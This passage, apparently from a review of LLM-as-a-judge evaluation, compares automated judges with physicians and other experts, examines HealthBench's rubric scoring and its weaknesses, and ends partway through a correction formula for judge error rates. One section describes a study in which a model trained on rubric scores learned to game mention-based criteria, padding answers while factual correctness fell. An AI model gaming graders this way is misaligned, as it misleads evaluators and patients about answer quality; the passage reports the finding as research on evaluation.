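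Feng, Patel and colleagues point to differences in the raters and the format. Their 149 physicians compared two answers side by side within their own specialties. The twelve New York physicians scored answers one at a time against a standard rubric, and are not known to have been matched by specialty. A cardiologist may see at once that an answer about heart failure contains the detail that matters, while a physician from another field may give more credit to fluent, well-organised prose. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thought holistic ratings would favour general-purpose models because these models are more fluent and conversational.

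The two studies also used different criteria. Clarity was one of four in the New York study but was not among the Real-POCQi criteria, which included sources, verifiability and clinical usefulness. Both lists are reasonable, but a tool that cites guidelines in dense prose would do better on the Real-POCQi list because the New York list penalizes unclear writing.

The source of the questions may matter most. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something like a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many physicians divide their questions this way, each study tested the systems on questions that suited the eventual winner, and both rankings could be right. To check this, one panel of physicians would have to rate the systems' answers to both sets of questions.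 Vishwanath and colleagues released only sample questions, so other researchers can't yet run that test.

The New York study also shows how much automated scores can differ from physicians' preferences. A panel of three AI models scored answers to 500 HealthBench tasks, and GPT-5.2 received 88.0 points out of 100 while OpenEvidence received 62.6. In the Real-POCQi study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. The GPT versions, questions and scoring methods differed, so the contrast does not prove that the AI panel was wrong. But a hospital that chose a product based on the panel's scores might buy one that its specialists like less.

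A judge that perfectly reproduced the New York physicians' ranking would disagree with the Real-POCQi physicians about which kind of product is better, and neither panel is obviously wrong. A hospital that wants to automate ratings of usefulness therefore has to compare the judge's ratings with those of the people who will use the answers, on the questions they ask. The prompt also has to name the intended reader, since an instruction to pick the more useful answer doesn't specify whether it is for a lung specialist or a patient.

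## Matching the consensus of experts

A judge can match the shared view of the people who rated an answer (panel consensus) without matching the view accepted in their field (professional consensus). The two are easy to confuse because researchers usually measure both by asking clinicians.

### Asking whether an answer fits accepted practice

The question usually used to rate agreement with professional consensus comes from Google's evaluation of Med-PaLM, an early medical language model. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians whether each answer agreed with a scientific consensus, such as a well-accepted guideline, opposed one, or concerned a topic with no clear consensus. The 140 questions came from collections of health questions asked by the public, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Other clinicians wrote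 answers for comparison, and the raters did not know the source of each answer.

| Source of the answers | Fitted the consensus | Contained incorrect or inappropriate content |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 92.9% | 1.4% |
| Med-PaLM | 92.6% | 18.7% |
| Flan-PaLM, the model behind Med-PaLM | 61.9% | 16.1% |

Med-PaLM matched the expert consensus as often as the clinicians did, but its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content 13 times as often. An answer can recommend the accepted treatment and still get a detail wrong, so accuracy still needs a separate check when the consensus rating is good.

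The option "no clear consensus" is useful because some medical questions are unsettled. But the percentages in the table include only answers that matched a consensus. A correct answer that doctors are divided would therefore be left out of the 92.6%, as would an answer that contradicted a guideline.

Accepted practice also varies by date and country. American cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, while European guidelines kept 140/90. A blood pressure of 134/84 therefore counts as hypertension under the current American guidelines, but not under the European ones or the earlier American ones. The nine clinicians who rated the Med-PaLM answers worked in the United States, Britain and India, and each answer was rated by only one of them. On a question about such a reading, the rating could depend on which clinician gave it.

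An LLM judge has the same problem, since it learned from text written in many countries over many years. Singhal and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce a past consensus. Evaluators can reduce the risk by putting the relevant guideline in the prompt, with its edition and country, and asking the judge whether the answer agrees with it, contradicts it or deals with something it doesn't cover.

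Clinicians can differ widely in how accurately they apply the same guideline. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026), eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into the three risk classes of a European cardiology guideline. Their agreement with the agreed correct classes ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93, and the pooled kappa was 0.52. An automated judge that perfectly matched the lowest-scoring clinician would apply the guideline just as poorly.

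Five of the eleven language models in the study matched or exceeded the pooled figure. But several models placed at least one patient two classes away from the correct one, which none of the clinicians did, so a model can have similar agreement to clinicians and still make more serious mistakes.

### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

Many poorer countries lack a full set of guidelines, so researchers there must rely more on local clinicians. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested whether five LLM judges could do the same work as doctors in Rwanda. *AI Consilium* describes this study's comparison on eleven criteria.

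The answers came from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), for which 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Five language models and a local doctor or nurse answered each one. Six doctors from a district hospital with three to five years of experience then rated the answers to 524 of the questions.

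The doctors graded answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria: alignment with medical consensus, comprehension of the question, recall of knowledge, logical reasoning, irrelevant content, omission of important information, possible extent of harm, likelihood of harm, clear communication, understanding of the local context, and potential for demographic bias. Most of the criteria came from the evaluation of Med-PaLM's successor. Rutunda and colleagues added or adapted the last two after consulting local organisations. The consensus criterion combines guidelines, evidence and expert opinion in a single grade, so a low grade does not show whether an answer contradicted accepted practice or no accepted practice existed.

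Two doctors rated each answer separately, then discussed their scores until they differed by at most one point on every criterion. The judges received the same criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

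| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher than the doctors on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient than the doctors on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| Best jury | 5 | Mixed |

The best jury gave Claude, Gemini and MedGemma different weights, which the researchers chose to bring its average scores as close as possible to the doctors'. Its gain of one criterion is therefore probably overstated. A jury that weighted all five judges equally matched the doctors on only one criterion.

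Matching an average is also easier than agreeing about particular answers. A judge that gave every answer 4.5 would match the doctors on any criterion where their average was 4.5. Answer by answer, Kendall's tau averaged 0.24 between a judge and a doctor and 0.37 between two doctors. The doctors' discussions raised their figure, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Tau averaged 0.51 between two judges, so it would be misleading to treat agreement among models as a sign that they agree with local doctors.

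The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias. They gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 responses a perfect score, while the doctors found bias in some of them. The criterion covers socioeconomic status as well as age, gender and ethnicity, so advice to refrigerate insulin might count as biased if the patient's home has no electricity. A clinic that relied on these judges would get almost no warning of biased answers.

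The doctors favoured answers by fellow clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family, with an odds ratio of 2.65 against at most 1.66. Williams and colleagues treat this as bias, but it may partly reflect Rwandan doctors' knowledge of what advice suits a Rwandan clinic. The doctors still gave the language models' answers higher scores overall.

Claude, the most expensive automated judge, cost about $0.12 per response, compared with $9.17 for a doctor. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the doctors' fee. At Claude's price, it would cost about $1.8 million, but the scores would be reliable substitutes for the doctors' averages on fewer than half of the criteria. Williams and colleagues suggest using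 juries where imprecision is tolerable, such as when screening out grossly unsuitable models.

The judges' prompt was simple and contained no Rwandan guidelines or information about local disease. Adding these might improve their scores, as might a simpler rating task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) had a judge and physicians sort answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.85. The Rwandan judges also used the doctors' criteria, so sharing a rubric was not enough there. Choosing one of four defined categories may be easier than giving eleven grades, though the two studies also differ in their questions and models.

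### The argument for replacing an expert

Suppose one of the three lawyers who rate a company's legal answers leaves, and an LLM judge agrees with the remaining two more closely than they agree with each other. The company already accepts either lawyer's ratings despite their disagreements, so it seems to have no reason to reject the judge's. This is the main argument for replacing experts with LLM judges, and several studies report agreement this close.

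For EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management. The experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, each with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. Two experts independently graded every answer from six models. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, marked the checklist and ranked the six answers. Grading all six took about five hours per question, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

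Even so, the experts often disagreed. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain had to choose among three growth plans, two of which involved a major expansion into Italy. A model recommended investing mainly in the German stores and testing the Italian market with a small pilot. Two experts gave this answer nearly the same checklist result, 2 and 1.5 points out of 8, but the first expert's five scores averaged 4.2 and the second's averaged 1.8.

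Arnal and colleagues then used DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge and had it fill in the same forms. The table shows Kendall's tau for each of the three ways of ordering the answers.

| | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In every row, the judge agreed with an expert more than a second expert did. Its average scores also ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did.

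*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 medical tests, reports a similar result for a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rated accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings. The paper compares this score with ratings by 20 clinicians, at least two of whom scored each item. The table gives intraclass correlations, calculated after removing differences in how strictly each rater scored.

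| | All 56 items | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and clinicians | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore and clinicians | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L and clinicians | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The evidence is too weak to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The 95% interval around the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and the jury did worse than the clinicians on clinical notes. The same reasoning would also justify replacing a clinician with BERTScore, which did better than the clinicians overall but can give a high score to an answer that wrongly omits the word "not".

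The comparison also favours the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the mean of the clinicians' ratings, which is less noisy than one person's ratings, but compared each clinician with a single colleague. If the clinicians were equally reliable and made independent errors, agreement of 0.43 between two of them implies about 0.51 between one clinician and the mean of two others. The jury's 0.47 would then be slightly lower than a clinician's agreement with the same kind of mean.

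*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by measuring both language models and a single physician against the majority vote of seven physicians. The task was to decide whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. On one system's summaries, a jury of ten language models reached a kappa of 0.81 with the majority, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury was probably at least as good as the physician, but not certainly better. On a second system's summaries, the gap was only 0.02. These results are good support for replacing a physician in a narrow yes-or-no check, but the question of whether advice is useful has no comparably clear answer.

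### What noisy experts do to the comparison

Arnal and colleagues reject the idea that their judge represents experts better than another expert would. They point out that the judge exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 an average of 4.54 compared with the experts' 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 compared with their 3.04. They consider the higher correlations an artefact of this wider spread.

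Stretched scores are a problem for anyone who uses a pass mark. EuroExec requires a rubric average of at least 3 for an answer to count as solved, and Mistral Large's overall average was above 3 when the experts scored it and below 3 when the judge did. But stretching cannot explain the correlations. Doubling every score's distance from the average leaves the scores in the same order, and Kendall's tau depends only on order. The judge also had its usual lead when it ranked the answers directly instead of scoring them.

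Noise in the experts' grades is a better explanation. Suppose that behind the grades there is an underlying consensus, the average that a very large panel of similar experts would reach, and that each expert's grade is this consensus plus an error. Let c be the correlation between one expert's grades and the consensus, and j the correlation between the judge's grades and the consensus. If all the errors are independent and the experts are equally reliable, then

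correlation between two experts = c²

correlation between the judge and one expert = jc

If two experts' scores correlate at 0.36, c is 0.60. A perfect scorer, with j equal to 1, would correlate at 0.60 with either expert, far above the 0.36 between the experts. A judge that correlates at 0.48 with either expert has a j of 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.80. Since 0.80 squared is 0.64, 36% of the variance in the judge's scores is unrelated to the consensus.

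A judge can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other and still be far from their consensus. It only has to be closer to that consensus than a single expert is, which is easier when the experts' grades are noisier, as they would be if the experts graded carelessly.

The calculation supports replacing some experts with the judge. With a j of 0.80, the judge would be about as close to the consensus as the average of three experts, so it would be a better choice than one more expert working alone. But the average of ten experts would reach 0.92. Running the judge ten times would remove only its random error, not a fixed preference such as one for long answers. The lawyers' company could reasonably let the judge fill the empty seat, but replacing all three lawyers would leave nobody to notice such a preference.

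Two patterns in the EuroExec results fit this explanation, and stretched scores would produce neither of them. The judge agreed more closely with the mean of two experts than with one expert, as expected if averaging removes noise. Its lead was also smallest on the checklist, where the experts agreed most and so had less noise in their grades.

The figures are only illustrative, because the formulas apply to Pearson correlations and EuroExec reports Kendall's tau, which is usually lower for the same data. Converting the taus as if the scores followed a normal distribution would raise j to about 0.94 and reduce the unexplained share to about one-eighth. However, j would be lower if the two experts differed in how strongly they correlated with the consensus. For example, if one expert had a correlation of 0.9 with the consensus and the other 0.4, their correlation with each other would still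 be 0.36, but a judge whose correlations with them averaged 0.48 would have a j of only 0.74.

The assumption of independent errors is the hardest to defend because experts can share a preference, such as a preference for long answers. A judge with the same preference will then seem more accurate than it is.

### Answers on which the experts agree

We can also separate noise in the experts' ratings from a judge's own errors by looking at answers on which the experts were unanimous. If a judge differed from the experts only because of that noise, most of its apparent error should disappear on these answers. Pakull and colleagues did this analysis in their audit of six judges on German clinical texts. They divided the texts into those where at most 60% of the clinicians chose the most common rating, those where more than 60% but not all did, and those where all did.

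For scores on a scale, they report that judges and clinicians diverged most where the clinicians agreed most, which is where the clinicians' scores are the best evidence of the right score. This finding depends on their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of the judge's scores with that of the clinicians' scores. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no score in common.

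Suppose four clinicians all give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 3. The judge's score matches none of theirs, so the divergence is 1. If two of the clinicians had given a 3 instead, the divergence would have been only 0.31. The measure is therefore stricter where experts agree, as Pakull and colleagues acknowledge, so a rise in divergence does not prove that the judges' scores were further off.

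Their other measure, the average distance between the judge's score and the clinicians' median, fell modestly as agreement rose, so the judges were slightly more accurate on the clearer cases. This is still a poor result, because the clinicians all agreed on some texts, and the remaining error on those came mainly from the judges. Each clinician on the panel had, by definition, no error on those texts. This advantage comes partly from selecting texts on which the ratings happened to coincide, and a new clinician would not have matched the panel on every one.

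The results were different when judges chose the better of two discharge summaries. The judges were much more accurate on pairs where the clinicians had a clearer majority than on pairs that divided them, partly because the judges rarely declared a tie when the clinicians were split. They did little better still when the clinicians were unanimous.

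## Grading against rubrics written by experts

A judge that scores usefulness from 1 to 5 has to decide what a useful answer would contain. An expert can decide this beforehand by writing a rubric for the particular question, so the judge only has to mark whether the answer meets each criterion. Most of the specialist judgment then comes from the expert rather than the judge.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

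HealthBench, the OpenAI test whose physicians often disagreed with one another, is the best-known example. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version, describes the procedure. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, and a negative value marks something the answer should not do. A language model, called the grader, takes one criterion at a time and marks it as met or not met. The score is

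S = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

One answer can score below zero, but the average over all conversations is clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a physician writes the rubric below for the anaphylaxis question. Answer A recommended injecting 0.5 mg of adrenaline into a vein, which can be fatal, and Answer B recommended injecting the same dose into the thigh muscle.

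| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends adrenaline by injection into a muscle | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Gives the dose as 0.5 mg | +8 | Met | Met |
| Says to repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement | +5 | Met | Met |
| Says to call for emergency help | +7 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends injecting this dose into a vein | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | 3 | 23 |
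| Score out of 30 | | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The grader has to treat epinephrine and adrenaline as the same drug, but it doesn't need to judge whether the intravenous route is dangerous, because the physician has already accounted for that danger in the last criterion.

The result therefore depends heavily on who wrote the rubric. If the first criterion had been "Recommends adrenaline" and the last had been missing, Answer A would have scored 23 out of 30, the same as Answer B, even if the grader made no mistakes. The weights matter too, since raising the value of calling for help from 7 to 10 would lower Answer B from 0.77 to 0.70. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason why one point is worth more than another.

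Some test designers give rubric writers strict instructions. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, requires complete sentences, so "Discuss with oncologist" becomes a statement that the response should recommend discussing the case with an oncologist. The writers also try their rubrics on several AI-generated answers, which can expose unclear wording before anyone relies on the scores.

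### Checking the grader

OpenAI compared its original grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had marked the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the grader scored a macro F1 of 0.709, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

F1 combines precision and recall, as it does for ROUGE. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of only 0.44.

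A macro F1 of 0.709 means that GPT-4.1 found roughly 55% of the criteria the physicians considered unmet, assuming it marked criteria as met about as often as they did. By the same calculation, one physician's marks would score about 0.68 against another's. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was low.

This check covered only 34 criteria shared by many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. Such criteria made up 85% of the 41,180 in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews.

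Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on case-specific criteria in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians mark whether model responses met the new criteria. A physician-led review settled disagreements. Nine grader set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, while one physician compared with the other scored 0.756. This comparison favours the graders, because they were scored against the settled verdicts, which are less noisy than a single physician's. Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5, so a specific criterion seems to reduce the advantage of a more knowledgeable grader.

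Neither check can show whether the criteria describe a good answer. With the weaker anaphylaxis rubric, a grader and a physician could agree on every mark, giving a macro F1 of 1, even though the dangerous answer and the safe one received the same score.

The choice of grader can still change scores considerably. GPT-4o-mini, the default grader in Inspect Evals, gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 0.505 on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with OpenAI's published 0.60. On a harder subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The samples and model settings may explain part of these differences, but the standard errors were only about 0.02. Scores from different graders should not appear in the same ranking.

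### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI designed the test and makes the highest-scoring model, so a replication with another company's grader would be useful.

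The new version also penalises length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system tuned for this test, gives the deduction as 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000. A 5,000-character answer therefore loses about 0.09. *InclusionMed* (2026) adds that the deduction applies to each answer before the scores are averaged.

The penalty doesn't make very short answers a good strategy. In MDIA's own tests, answers under 2,000 characters had an average rubric score of 0.47, while those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters had 0.71. On the original HealthBench, which had no length penalty, answers that physicians wrote without AI scored only 0.13. The scores alone don't show whether the rubrics exposed real gaps in those answers or rewarded a thoroughness that physicians considered unnecessary.

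### A surgical judge with four categories

Physicians can also write a general rubric that defines a few possible verdicts. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* is the most encouraging example. Its LLM judge assessed an assistant that answers questions from Mayo Clinic patients before and after surgery. Two physicians classified each of 1,285 exchanges and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge then classified the same exchanges.

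| Question | Assistant's response | Exchanges, by physicians' verdict | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the assistant's scope | Accurate, relevant and safe | 884 | 94.1% |
| Within its scope | Wrong, incomplete or otherwise inadequate | 324 | 90.7% |
| Outside its scope | Declined or redirected | 44 | 95.5% |
| Outside its scope | Answered anyway | 33 | 84.9% |

Overall agreement was 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.852. When the researchers merged the categories into correct and incorrect responses, the judge flagged 322 of the 357 incorrect ones, a recall of 90%. It also flagged 50 correct responses, for a precision of 87%.

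The prompt gave the judge excerpts from approved clinical guidance, a clear definition of each verdict, and rules for borderline cases such as wound problems and requests about medication. The team had refined these rules on 132 invented questions before testing the judge on real patients' questions. The rubric did not list required points for each question.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the assistant and the judge, which could have led it to repeat its own mistakes. The high recall suggests that this was not a large problem, perhaps because the judge could consult guidance that the assistant had not retrieved. The categories don't separate an incomplete answer about showering from a dangerous one about blood thinners, so the 90% doesn't show how many of the serious errors the judge caught. The exchanges also came from only 112 patients, about 11 per patient, so the published confidence intervals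 are probably too narrow.

### Marking single points and adding them up

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search for information and write long reports. Claude Opus 4.8, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics. It produced 44,102 criteria from Wikipedia articles, about 300 for each of 144 tasks, and a report meets each criterion by covering a particular relationship between two subjects. People were involved only at the checking stage.

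Three judges marked criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the researchers compared 3,695 of these marks with labels reviewed by people. They then merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" and repeated the comparison.

| Judge | Macro F1, two labels | Macro F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

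Agreement was higher with two labels for every judge, so Huang and colleagues use two labels for scoring. But the judges gave three-way verdicts in both columns. Merging two of the labels removes every disagreement between those two, so some improvement was likely whatever the judges did. The result supports reporting marks as met or unmet, but it doesn't show that a judge decides better when its prompt offers only two choices.

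Three experts also rated 72 whole reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. Within each task, the automated scores ranked the reports much as the experts did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.696 to 0.751. This is strong agreement for long reports, but the experts assessed how well the reports covered a subject, and a report can mention the right relationships and still contain false statements elsewhere.

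How the researchers combined the marks made a large difference. Their formula gives extra credit to a report that follows a chain of related points and balances this against coverage of the main topics. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the experts' judgments of overall quality, compared with 0.597 for the plain share of criteria met, calculated from the same marks. The researchers compared several formulas on the same 72 reports, so part of this lead may be luck, but the gap is a reason not to assume that adding up points measures overall quality. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that falls below a minimum level of coverage.

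### Missing and mistaken criteria

A rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain but can't foresee every error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limitation by planting errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. OpenAI's o3 wrote the answers, and another model without access to the rubrics inserted one error into each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a drug unsafe for the patient. Clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

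In all three tests, both versions most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. A rubric unaffected by the errors would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, while HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably because HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question in their data, compared with 11 for HealthBench. Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench with two other graders, so a better grader would not solve the problem.

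Rubric authors often anticipate some errors, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait. Wrong doses are much harder to list, because an author can't predict which drugs an answer will mention or which wrong figures it will give. Reviewers agreed strongly that errors in doses and thresholds could affect care, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected worst.

A checker that searches for evidence on each claim found many of the errors that rubrics missed. When Farrow and colleagues tested it on 380 pairs with tied scores, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. Rubrics are better at finding omissions and searches are better at finding false additions, so it is sensible to use both. The planted errors show how sensitive the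 rubrics are, but not how often real answers contain such errors.

A criterion can also be wrong. While adapting HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found one that deducted 8 points for recommended first aid. The rubric for another case both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a drug. Other criteria were correct only in the country they came from. In a case about chest pain, the original rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. A response from Claude Opus 5.5 that correctly told a Japanese user to call 119 scored 0.51 with a translation of that rubric and 0.84 with the version adapted for Japan.

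Such errors may not show up in a ranking. The translated and adapted rubrics ranked 18 models similarly (tau = 0.817), but when the grader marked identical responses with both, its verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged ones. Hisada and colleagues explain that these changes partly cancel out when averaged over a case. The translated rubrics might therefore be adequate for a developer choosing a model, but they would not be reliable enough for a hospital checking individual answers.

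### Credit for mentioning a point

Most criteria reward an answer for containing something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified HealthBench's criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that such criteria carried 76.1% of the weight, while those concerning errors or unwanted content carried 22.5%. An answer to the anaphylaxis question could get all 7 points even if it mentioned emergency help only in its last line, after three paragraphs on the history of adrenaline.

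To see what happens when a model exploits this, the researchers trained a small model to maximise its scores on medical questions, using rubrics written by models. Three leading models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when the prompt included the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. HealthBench's human-written rubrics showed the same pattern.

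The evidence that these answers became worse comes from other LLM judges, and no physicians compared the answers. The finding is more convincing because such judges often favour long answers, yet here they rejected the longer ones. The finding applies most directly to systems that developers have tuned to a rubric, because an untuned model has had less opportunity to learn which additions earn points.

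Graders also gave answers undeserved credit. The researchers examined 53,447 marks that the training grader had awarded and all three leading models rejected. In 36% of them, the answer had met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In another 35%, the grader had given credit for something the answer left unstated. In most of the rest, the answer had only mentioned a related idea or matched the general topic. A lenient grader might make the first mistake with a criterion such as "Gives 0.5 mg of adrenaline into a muscle" by crediting Answer A for the dose alone. Splitting the criterion in two makes this error less likely.

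LLM judges are sometimes stricter than experts. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, the LLM judges were somewhat less willing than physicians to award points for desirable content.

### When a model writes the rubric

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so developers increasingly have models write them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose the better answer in each pair using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the annotators' rubric.

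| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, and for most of them the gap was about 27 points. Having a model write more rubrics for each task did not close the gap. The methods tested recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion.

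One task was to calculate what 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate. A similar rubric for a medical question could reward a precise dose for a child even if the question didn't include the child's weight.

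Even with human-written rubrics, judges sometimes noted that an answer failed an essential requirement and then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Calculating the score outside the model, as HealthBench does, prevents this mistake.

The 27-point gap is probably larger than most users would see. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted, which is why some judges did worse than guessing. The tasks covered general chat, coding and science, so the size of the gap in medicine or law is unknown. Model-written rubrics can also work better when the model is given the facts. In a separate experiment by Farrow and colleagues, a model wrote medical rubrics based on reference information. Under these rubrics, the correct answer scored higher than a hard-to-detect false one in about 79% of pairs, counting ties as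 half.

A model that writes a rubric may also favour systems like itself. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the DRBench Pro criteria, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, Claude still led, but its margin over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Experts can save time by editing a model's draft. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the existing physician-written criteria. Specialists accepted 81% of its proposals and rewrote 4% of the criteria from scratch. The model was good at replacing emergency numbers and drug names, but it tended to add conditions. Physicians had to remove duplicates, split compound criteria and change the weights. The plan allowed about one hour of physicians' time per case, including two independent reviews. Adapting an expert's rubric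 is easier than writing one, so a model's first draft for a new question would probably need more correction.

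## Correcting automated scores with a small expert sample

Suppose a hospital can afford to have clinicians grade 200 answers, while an automated judge can grade 10,000. The clinicians' verdicts show how the judge errs, and two formulas use them to correct its overall pass rate. The formulas don't change individual verdicts, so a dangerous answer that the judge passed remains marked as a pass. Both treat the clinicians' verdicts as correct, so they estimate the pass rate the clinicians would have given if they had graded every answer.

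In the 100-answer example, the judge wrongly failed 3 of the 90 good answers and caught only 2 of the 10 faulty ones, so it passed 95 in all. We assume for now that these rates hold exactly for all 10,000 answers.

### Adjusting for the judge's error rates

Rogan and Gladen published the first formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. A pass is the positive result here, so sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of faulty answers that it fails (recall of faulty answers in earlier sections).

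The judge's passes include good answers and faulty ones it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 87/90, or 0.967, and specificity is 0.20. The formula gives (0.95 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.967 + 0.20 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.167, which is the correct 90%.

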